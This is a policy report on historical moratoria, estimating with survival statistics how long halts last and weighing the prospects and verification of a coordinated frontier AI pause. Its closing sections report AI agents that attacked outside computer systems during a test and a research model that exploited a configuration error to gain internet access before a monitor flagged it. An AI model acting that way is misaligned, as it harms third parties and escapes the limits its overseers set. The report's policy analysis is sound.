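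Some of these dates are open to argument. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* dates the recombinant DNA letter to 26 July 1974. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that the Asilomar participants agreed on 27 February 1975 that "the pause is over". But they kept some experiments off limits, and their agreements stayed largely in place until the end of 1978. Counting those restrictions as part of the halt makes it 53 months long instead of seven.

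The H5N1 moratorium ended at different times in different places. When the scientists called it off, CIDRAP reported that Ron Fouchier expected to restart his non-NIH-funded work within weeks, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka had to wait for new American funding rules, which came a month later. The length of the 1958 test moratorium is the hardest to measure, because the American promise formally lapsed after 14 months but nobody resumed testing for another 20.

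### Why a simple average misleads

Four of the first six halts have ended, and they lasted just under 23 months on average. That figure is too low for halts in general because it leaves out the two longest, which have not ended.

The duration of a halt that is still in force is censored, meaning that we know how long it has lasted so far but not how long it will last. Longer halts are more likely to be unfinished at any given moment, so leaving out unfinished halts biases the average downwards. Treating the two unfinished halts as if they ended today raises the average to almost nine years, but the American halt in nuclear testing then accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total duration, and the final lengths of both halts are still unknown.

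### A survival estimate in steps

The Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical trials, includes unfinished cases without requiring an assumption about when they will end. It treats all six halts as if they began on the same day. Each time one ends, the method multiplies the share surviving so far by the fraction of the remaining halts that continued. An unfinished halt counts as running up to its present length, then drops out of the calculation without counting as an ending.

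| Months after the start | Halts still running just before | Calculation | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 5/6 | 5/6 (83%) |
| 12 | 5 | 5/6 × 4/5 | 4/6 (67%) |
| 34 | 4 | 4/6 × 3/4 | 3/6 (50%) |
| 38 | 3 | 3/6 × 2/3 | 2/6 (33%) |

The median halt lasted 34 months, the point at which half had ended. The next halt to end lasted 38 months, so any figure between the two is defensible. The remaining two halts, a third of the total, have not ended, and their exact lengths do not affect the median. For example, dating the restraint on heritable editing from the 1997 Oviedo Convention would lengthen it by about eighteen years without changing the median.

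Here the method gives the same answer as counting survivors, because both unfinished halts are longer than all the finished ones. The results can differ when an unfinished halt is shorter than a finished one. For example, the suspension of gain-of-function research that began in May 2025 has lasted 19 months. With that as a seventh case, the share surviving falls to 6/7 and then 5/7 after the first two endings. The suspension leaves the count at month 19, so four halts remain. One of them ends at month 34, which reduces the share to 5/7 × 3/4, or 54%, and at month 38 it falls to 36%. The median rises to 38 months, although nobody knows whether the new suspension will last that long.

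### How much the answer depends on coding

The six-case estimate treats the births of gene-edited children in China as a breach of the halt to heritable editing, not as its end. If a halt ends when someone openly defies it, this one ended in November 2018, after 35 months. The median would stay at 34 months, but only one of the six halts would survive, and only two would last at least three years.

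| Coding | Halts | Median (months) | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six episodes | 6 | 34 | 33% |
| The 2018 births count as an ending | 6 | 34 | 17% |
| The 1958 moratorium ends when the US promise lapsed | 6 | 14 | 33% |
| Add the Soviet and French test halts | 8 | 34 | 25% |
| Also add the test halts that Russia, Britain, France and China still observe | 12 | 41 | 50% |

The median is less robust than it looks. It stays at 34 months in three of the five rows because the 1958–61 moratorium is the middle case each time. Counting that moratorium as ending when it formally expired cuts the median by more than half.

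Adding only the Soviet and French halts also skews the sample, because both ended. Each of the other four older nuclear powers has its own halt still in force, and including those raises the surviving share to half. But these halts are hardly independent. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in October 2026 that an American test would probably set off "a chain reaction" of tests by other countries. If he is right, five halts that have each lasted about thirty years or more could all end within a year or two, so they should carry less weight than five independent ones.

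The six original halts are too few to estimate the typical length precisely. If they were a random sample, the probability of all six falling on the same side of the true median would be 2 in 64, so there would be a 97% chance that the median lay between the shortest halt, at seven months, and the longest, at more than 34 years. The sample is also not random, because historians are unlikely to remember a halt that collapsed after three weeks, so the typical halt is probably shorter than these figures suggest.

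### What ended them

All three finished halts to biology research ended when new rules replaced them, and the length of each depended heavily on how fast people could write those rules. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had a deadline of noon on the last day and drafted their statement overnight. Fredrickson, who later ran NIH, recounts that four or five people voted against it. The next day, NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for government-supported laboratories. The gain-of-function pause lasted five times as long as the halt that Asilomar ended, mostly because officials were slow to write the new policy.

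These halts could end without agreement that the work was safe. At Asilomar, participants received a letter from Science for the People asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had more say, but they never formally discussed it. The flu researchers had set modest aims for their halt. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) lists them as explaining the benefits of the work, describing the safety measures and giving governments time to review their policies. The researchers could achieve the first two by themselves. Richard Ebright, who also criticised the later gain-of-function rules, called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits.

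Stated end dates have had little effect. The 60-day flu research moratorium lasted a year, the one-year nuclear test moratorium lasted almost three years, and the nine-month American test moratorium has lasted 34 years. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended its three-month moratorium to seven months. Extending a halt may take only an announcement, but someone has to take responsibility for resuming. Halts that ended on schedule may have attracted less attention, so this pattern could be weaker than it looks.

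Gorbachev's halt on nuclear testing came closest to expiring. His last extension ran out on 1 January 1987. According to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, the Soviet Union announced on 5 February that the halt was over because the United States had not stopped testing, and it set off its next explosion three weeks later. Calling this a defection would be harsh, since the Soviet Union had kept its promise for longer than it originally offered and no other country had joined it.

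In 1961 and 1995, nuclear testing halts ended because a participant defected. In August 1959 the Soviet Union had said it would not resume testing as long as the Western powers also held back. The United States and Britain did, but France started testing in 1960, and the Soviet Union cited the French programme and international tension when it resumed. Leaving France out of the moratorium had given the Soviet Union an excuse. In January 1993 President Mitterrand said that France would extend its own halt for as long as the United States and Russia did (Medalia 2006, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*). His successor resumed testing in 1995, although both countries were still abstaining.

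### How nine months became 34 years

The American halt to nuclear testing is the best example of a temporary measure becoming a norm. A 1992 law stopped tests for nine months, set strict conditions on any that followed, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* recounts that the Clinton administration drafted a plan in spring 1993 to resume testing and seek a treaty that would still allow explosions of up to one kiloton. After *The Washington Post* revealed the plan at the end of April, campaigners and members of Congress organised letters from 38 senators and 159 representatives who wanted the halt extended.

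In July 1993 Clinton extended the US moratorium on nuclear testing until September 1994, on condition that no other country tested. China tested on 5 October 1993, which gave him grounds to resume testing after only three months, but he extended the halt again the following March. In January 1995 he continued it until a test ban treaty came into force, provided that countries signed one by the end of September 1996. They signed it about a week before that deadline. The treaty has still not come into force, so the halt, which once looked temporary, now has no foreseeable end.

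The halt might easily have ended in 1993, and campaigners had to defend it several times later. Until August 1995, American officials debated allowing tests of up to 500 tons. In June 1996 the Senate voted 53 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have permitted some testing after the September deadline. Once the United States had signed the treaty, anyone who wanted to resume testing had to argue against an international commitment as well as a domestic policy.

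Resuming nuclear testing has also become harder in practice. The United States would need 24 to 36 months to conduct a test after a presidential decision to resume, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. A long preparation time gives opponents time to object and makes a sudden breach less likely, although a simple explosion for political effect might take less time than a scientifically useful test.

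After a halt ends, another often follows. The three powers that resumed nuclear testing after the 1958 moratorium signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two years after resuming. The Soviet Union announced another halt in 1991, and France stopped testing for good within five months of resuming. The US government withheld funding from gain-of-function research again more than seven years after lifting its first pause. The survival estimate treats every ending as final, so it does not account for these later halts.

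### Do halts last because they cost little?

The record offers only weak evidence that short halts are the ones that end in guidelines. Halts that ended this way lasted 7, 12 and 38 months, while the other finished halts lasted 19, 34 and 41. The 38-month halt, the gain-of-function pause, outlasted the superpowers' test moratorium. Long halts may survive because nobody gave up much.

There is better evidence that halts last when the parties have little to gain from breaking them. France broke its halt on nuclear testing in 1995 because it had work to finish. It stopped again after a final series of tests and has not tested for almost 31 years, though it has also signed a test-ban treaty. The United States has little to gain from testing, and only a few couples have no alternative to heritable editing.

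But how little people give up by halting can't fully explain how long halts last. The 1974 letter left most recombinant DNA research free to continue, yet that halt ended after seven months. China stopped testing nuclear weapons when it probably had much more to learn from further tests than the United States did. Kimball (2025) argues in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the taboo on testing impedes developing more advanced warheads, even for countries with long test records.

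A better predictor of how long a halt lasts may be whether there is an accepted procedure for ending it. Molecular biologists and flu researchers wanted to go back to work, and a conference or a government department could write rules that allowed them to. A nuclear power that has stopped testing has no equivalent body to ask, so it can only keep abstaining or test and face the consequences.

The benefits given up under a halt also change while it is in force. American laboratories have spent three decades learning to manage without nuclear explosions, so testing offers them less now than it did in 1992. Testing therefore has little to offer partly because the halt has lasted so long. The benefits given up by halting heritable editing may be growing. According to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*, more patients are receiving gene-editing treatments for inherited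 diseases, but they can still pass the mutation on to their children.

In 2025 South Africa's national health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable genome editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national meeting in October 2026 on whether the country should ever allow the practice, and with what safeguards. If South Africa or another country licenses a particular use, rules will have replaced the halt there, as they did after earlier halts in biology.

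## Where do the precedents fail to fit AI?

Most of the differences between frontier AI and technologies people have halted make a coordinated pause less likely. AI is worth far more money, rival militaries want it, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous system. But frontier training still depends on enormous data centres and on chips from a few suppliers. While it does, governments could enforce a limit on AI more easily than they can enforce the halt to heritable gene editing.

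### Which technology does AI resemble?

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that the best model depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful guide. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, governments may have to rely on shared norms, as in genetic engineering. If it poses little risk, they can leave most decisions to private organisations, as they did with the internet.

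Frontier AI is expensive to build today, which makes it more like nuclear technology. But the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so the resemblance may not last.

Encryption is the least encouraging precedent for an AI pause. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades. Academics at first accepted that some security review was legitimate, but this agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and most of the restrictions were gone within a few years. They had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. The comparison with AI is imperfect because few people thought encryption could cause a catastrophe, but it shows how growing commercial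 demand can lead to the removal of a security restriction.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Experts also disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can supply precise concepts, help identify policies that would fail, and make ambitious proposals respectable. In the late 1940s, for instance, governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

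This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but estimating a probability does require similar cases, because a base rate from technologies unlike AI could be badly wrong.

### Commercial value

In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest stock market debut ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported the company's value at that price. By the end of the first day, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion. By comparison, the heritable-editing company Preventive has raised about $30 million.

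Much of AI's value also goes to the companies that build it, unlike the value of geoengineering, so AI developers and their shareholders have more reason to fight a halt.

In his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that countries found it easier to give up a technology on their own when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it. He thought these features were absent or weaker in AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible. Public unease has grown since he wrote, but companies still earn money from each model while they build the next.

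The best reply is that a pause could leave existing products on sale, as in the AI Futures Project's plan. Companies would save the cost of training new models, and if the rule bound all the leading companies, none would have to fear another overtaking it. This would reduce the cost of a pause but not remove it, because investors are presumably paying for future growth as well as current sales. AI's commercial value therefore still makes a pause substantially less likely.

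### The number and spread of developers

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorsteinson doubts that a voluntary AI moratorium could work as the 1974 moratorium did. Molecular biologists were few and mostly in the United States, while AI researchers are numerous and spread around the world. The biologists also expected to resume their work within months, whereas a useful AI pause might need to last much longer and have no set end.

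Most AI researchers could not build a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, or perhaps only thousands counting just the technical staff of the leading companies. That is still far too many people for a moratorium to rely on personal contacts, as the 1974 moratorium did, but governments could plausibly keep track of them.

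A bigger problem comes after training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models and would fit on a portable drive. If a developer released a dangerous model, nobody could recall it. Even if the developer kept the model private and later deleted it, rivals could not be sure that no copies remained.

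An AI pause would therefore have to be stricter than earlier halts. He Jiankui's breach of the halt to heritable editing led to three births, and the halt survived. But one breach of an AI pause could let anyone with a few suitable chips run a dangerous system.

### Military rivalry

Nuclear testing is the only one of the four main cases in which military rivals had to stop together. AI development may be harder to give up than testing was. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had large arsenals that worked without further tests, but a country that stops developing AI may fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

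In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, a government that fears extinction may hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. He likens this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can succeed only together, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Reassurance could then be enough to keep both from racing. Carlsmith admits that this fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, since that government would race anyway and wouldn't want even a mutual halt.

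Fear of rivals could also encourage restraint. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that countries might take extreme preventive action if they thought American AI threatened their survival. The United States could reduce this risk by showing that it would not use AI to threaten them. But it could do this while still developing more powerful models, so the argument supports restraint in using AI more than it supports a pause.

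The terms of an agreement would also matter. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works Hatz reviews contrasts this with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. China could see an AI pause that kept every country at its current level as another Baruch Plan, while Washington would be hard to persuade to accept a pause that let China catch up.

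Rivals would also struggle to agree on how to end a pause. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret safety evidence before approving its next model, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would show such evidence to an international body with Chinese staff, because its best algorithms might leak. The biologists of 1974 didn't have this problem because they expected to publish their methods.

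Military rivalry makes an agreement between states much less likely. It has less effect on an agreement among American companies, which would also count as a coordinated pause, but those companies would still worry about Chinese competitors.

### General use

A nuclear test has few uses beyond developing and checking weapons, while AI is useful in almost every kind of work. Like pesticides and dams, AI may be too widely used for a disaster to stop it. Vaynman and Volpe found no arms control agreements limiting semiconductors or high-performance computers. If those are the closest precedents for AI, the historical success rate is zero, though states had little reason to try.

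However, a pause would stop only new frontier models. Doctors and programmers could keep using their current tools, just as nuclear power stations could keep running under a test ban. AI's many uses also give people different reasons to oppose it. Scher and colleagues point out that people who are not worried about losing control of AI could still support a halt because they fear mass unemployment, biological weapons or war. AI's wide range of uses therefore probably lowers the chance of a pause only a little.

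### Defining what is forbidden

The 1974 letter described its two forbidden kinds of experiment in a few sentences. An AI pause is meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, but nobody can predict exactly which training run will produce them. Most proposals therefore limit the amount of computation, which is easier to measure.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four would make training illegal above a set amount of total compute, but their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

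According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and their computation had been growing about fivefold a year. The lowest proposed limit would ban even runs a hundredth of that size. The highest would not stop any runs until the largest had grown tenfold, which would take about a year and a half at that rate. Supporters of a limit on computation therefore disagree about whether it should stop any runs now.

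The amount of computation used in training is also an incomplete measure of a model's danger. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, or get better answers by letting it run longer on each problem. A limit on training doesn't restrict how long a model can run.

But rivals have accepted imperfect limits before. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a 151-kiloton explosion is hardly more dangerous. Negotiators could likewise set a numerical limit for AI and revise it later. The difficulty of defining the limit would probably delay an agreement rather than prevent one.

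### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve, and earlier halts had no close parallel to this problem. Nuclear tests, by contrast, became easier to detect over time.

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance is falling vary widely. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that it halves every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median reduction of about tenfold a year, but its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes its method as unreliable. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

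For each rate, the table shows how long a project with a tenth or a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need to match what the leader had when it stopped. These times assume that progress continues at the same rate and that the smaller project has access to the best algorithms.

| Source | Yearly reduction | With a tenth of the computing power | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
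| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3–3.3 years | 2.6–6.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| Barnett | 3- to 60-fold | 7 months–2.1 years | 1.1–4.2 years |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest reason to expect slower erosion. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

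Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more at larger scales. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If this pattern holds generally, a secret project with a small cluster would benefit much less from new algorithms than the published rates suggest. But the team's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so they had to extrapolate to frontier scale.

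Progress would probably also slow during a pause. Scher guesses that if countries outlawed frontier research, the effort going into it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. AI systems that do research could offset part of that drop, since a secret project could copy them instead of recruiting people.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but that a pause meant to last decades might erode and fail. Better algorithms are therefore more likely to shorten a pause than to prevent one from starting. They still make a pause somewhat less likely to start, since governments may not bother with an agreement they expect to fail.

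### No equivalent of simulated testing

Simulation let nuclear powers keep their weapons without test explosions, and embryo testing gives most at-risk couples an alternative to heritable editing. AI developers have no comparable way to get the benefits of a more capable model without building one.

Existing models are a partial substitute because companies could keep selling them and finding new uses for them. Narrow systems, such as those built for one kind of medical research, could also provide some of the benefits. Carlsmith describes a proposal to build only tools that don't combine high capability, generality and autonomy, but suspects people would give up more than its supporters hope.

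A pause is less likely without a substitute for the paused activity, but a good substitute could also weaken the pause, and a perfect one would leave it with little effect. Nuclear powers used simulations to continue developing weapons, and AI companies might make existing models more capable by running them for longer.

### What makes AI easier to halt

Few companies can train a frontier model, and they depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore track or halt the production of new AI chips at a small number of sites. They have no comparable group of suppliers through which to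 stop a fertility clinic from editing embryos.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. Researchers using public information have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They matched only 15% to particular buildings, but they looked only for large sites.

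AI developers also warn about their own work, as Berg's group did in 1974. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A regulator or legislator who wants a pause can cite these warnings from the developers who would have to stop work.

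This advantage is smaller than it looks. Berg had already stopped his own experiment when he asked others to defer theirs, while the AI companies continue to compete. The companies' leaders also don't speak for a united field. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that can outperform people at everything, while most saw a smaller chance. Vermeer thinks a moratorium is unlikely to succeed without more agreement about the risks, although a serious incident might create that agreement.

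The physical advantages may also disappear. Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could regain it. A country that refuses inspections could later accept them, and governments could reduce the influence of AI companies. Chips would be difficult to find once they had spread widely, and new algorithms and dangerous models would be almost impossible to take back. Nuclear powers abandoned one halt and agreed to another two years later, but governments may not get a second chance to halt AI.

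### How could anyone check?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verifying a limit on computation into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding chips that already exist, and checking how owners use the chips in declared sites. Tracking new chips is practical because the supply chain is concentrated. Inspectors could check declared sites with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and controls built into the chips. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. If these checks left too much doubt, inspectors could have the power cut off.

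Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings about visibility with a rough calculation of how quickly a secret site could exceed a limit. The calculation uses an average of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
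|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 | Almost nothing | 5 years | 500 years |

A loose limit is much easier to verify than a strict one. A site too small to notice would need years to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but only a month to exceed one of 10^24. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of no more than sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. But a stricter limit also leaves more room for algorithms to improve before the permitted models become dangerous, so negotiators would have to choose between a limit that is easier to verify and one that stays effective for longer.

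Satellites and power records work best for finding data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could not rule out their existence. Even the claim that sites of 10,000 are mostly detectable comes from a single study, whose image classifier found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better.

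A training run also produces no signal like the shock wave from a nuclear test. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers, so inspectors would have to go in. The test-ban talks around 1960 failed partly over this kind of access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on processors that both sides trust. The records would provide raw evidence of how the owner used declared chips, but would not cover undeclared ones.

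Limits on research would be even harder to check. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, according to work that Scher cites. He lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors like those at American nuclear plants, interviews with researchers, and automated reviews of companies' code. Some are not ready to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members one of the strongest powers on his list, the right to inspect any site at short notice, but no member has ever used it.

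Other questions are more political than technical. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone found a violation. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

Verifying a short pause with a high limit on computation looks feasible if both sides admit inspectors, but verifying a decades-long halt that also covers research does not look feasible with current methods.

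### The four cases compared with AI

None of the four main cases closely matches AI. Nuclear testing involved military rivals and large physical installations, but companies had little to gain from it. Recombinant DNA alarmed experts and later became very profitable, but the halt ended before then. No case combined military rivalry with great commercial value, so their success is weak evidence that a halt could survive both.

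| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear testing | Heritable editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value at the time | None yet | Little | Little | Little, but growing | Trillions of dollars |
| Who could go ahead | A small group of laboratories | Specialised laboratories | A few states | Skilled embryologists and gene editors | A few companies, with others close behind |
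| Military value | Some, later | Some | High | Little | High |
| What could continue | Most of the field | Work on unenhanced viruses | Weapons design and nuclear power | Laboratory research and non-heritable editing | Use of existing models |
| Is the forbidden act clear? | Yes | Often disputed | Mostly | Yes | No agreed limit |
| Does cheating get easier? | Little change in seven months | Gradually | No, detection improved | Yes, as methods improve | Yes, perhaps quickly |
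| Substitute | Safer experiments | Weakened viruses, for some questions | Simulation | Embryo testing, for most couples | Existing and narrow models, in part |
| Main means of enforcement | Colleagues and funders | Government funding | Fear of rivals' response | National laws and professional norms | Control of chips and data centres |
| How others could detect a breach | Publications and gossip | Grant reports and publications | Seismometers | Usually only if someone talks | Satellites and inspectors, for large sites |
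| Experts' view of the danger | Uncertain, but leaders stopped first | Divided | Fallout feared, need for tests disputed | Broad agreement that it is not yet safe | Leaders alarmed, field divided |

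## Has AI development been paused before?

Individual AI companies have paused parts of their work, but no two leading developers or states have agreed to stop together. In 2023 the leading companies ignored a request for a six-month halt. In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training twice, for two weeks and then for eleven days, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. This record is short, but unlike the older cases, it involves the same companies, rivalries and sums of money as a coordinated AI pause would.

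### The 2023 letter

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, then the most capable public model. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

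No leading developer paused in response. That May, Google announced it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a new AI developer, xAI, in the same year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, so OpenAI may have met the letter's terms for a while. But he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail and did not say OpenAI was complying with it, so the gap in training is no better evidence of restraint than the absence of mirror bacteria.

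The call was a warning from experts that no accident had prompted, and most of its best-known signatories did not run the laboratories that would have had to stop. In 1974, by contrast, biologists gave up experiments of their own and asked others to do the same.

The 2023 proposal stated its terms more clearly than most of what the companies have offered since. It specified a level of capability, a minimum length and a requirement that outsiders be able to verify the pause, but did not explain how to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4.

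### Support from inside the companies

By July 2026, many of the people who would have to pause their work were asking for help to slow down. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. The leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories worried that this might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results.

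The signatories asked for much less than the 2023 letter had. They requested government help with pacing tools but did not commit anyone to using them. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

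Two developments persuaded Amodei to go further in September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. And in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems outside the company during a test. The attack did minimal harm, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

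Amodei's essay proposes three steps. The first is for each company to give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as its employees, so they can check its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic committed to the first and called on governments to require it of other companies.

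Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also backed a slower pace that month, but such endorsements don't oblige a company to delay any particular model. Altman apparently considered a firmer step as well. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, although consensus might be difficult to reach. Several researchers had recently resigned or given public warnings. Nine days later, OpenAI unilaterally stopped some of its training.

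### OpenAI's two halts

The September halt was OpenAI's second of the summer. The first followed the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each affected project to decide which could safely resume.

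A second warning concerned Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow work on such a model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers tested their safeguards on smaller runs. Many other projects could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

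Customers would hardly have noticed OpenAI's two-week training halt. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the halt would affect later ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of its warning about the model.

The second halt began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. An automated monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training its newest generation of models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment work. The company said it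 might pause again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an eleven-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened its security and barred the models from the internet.

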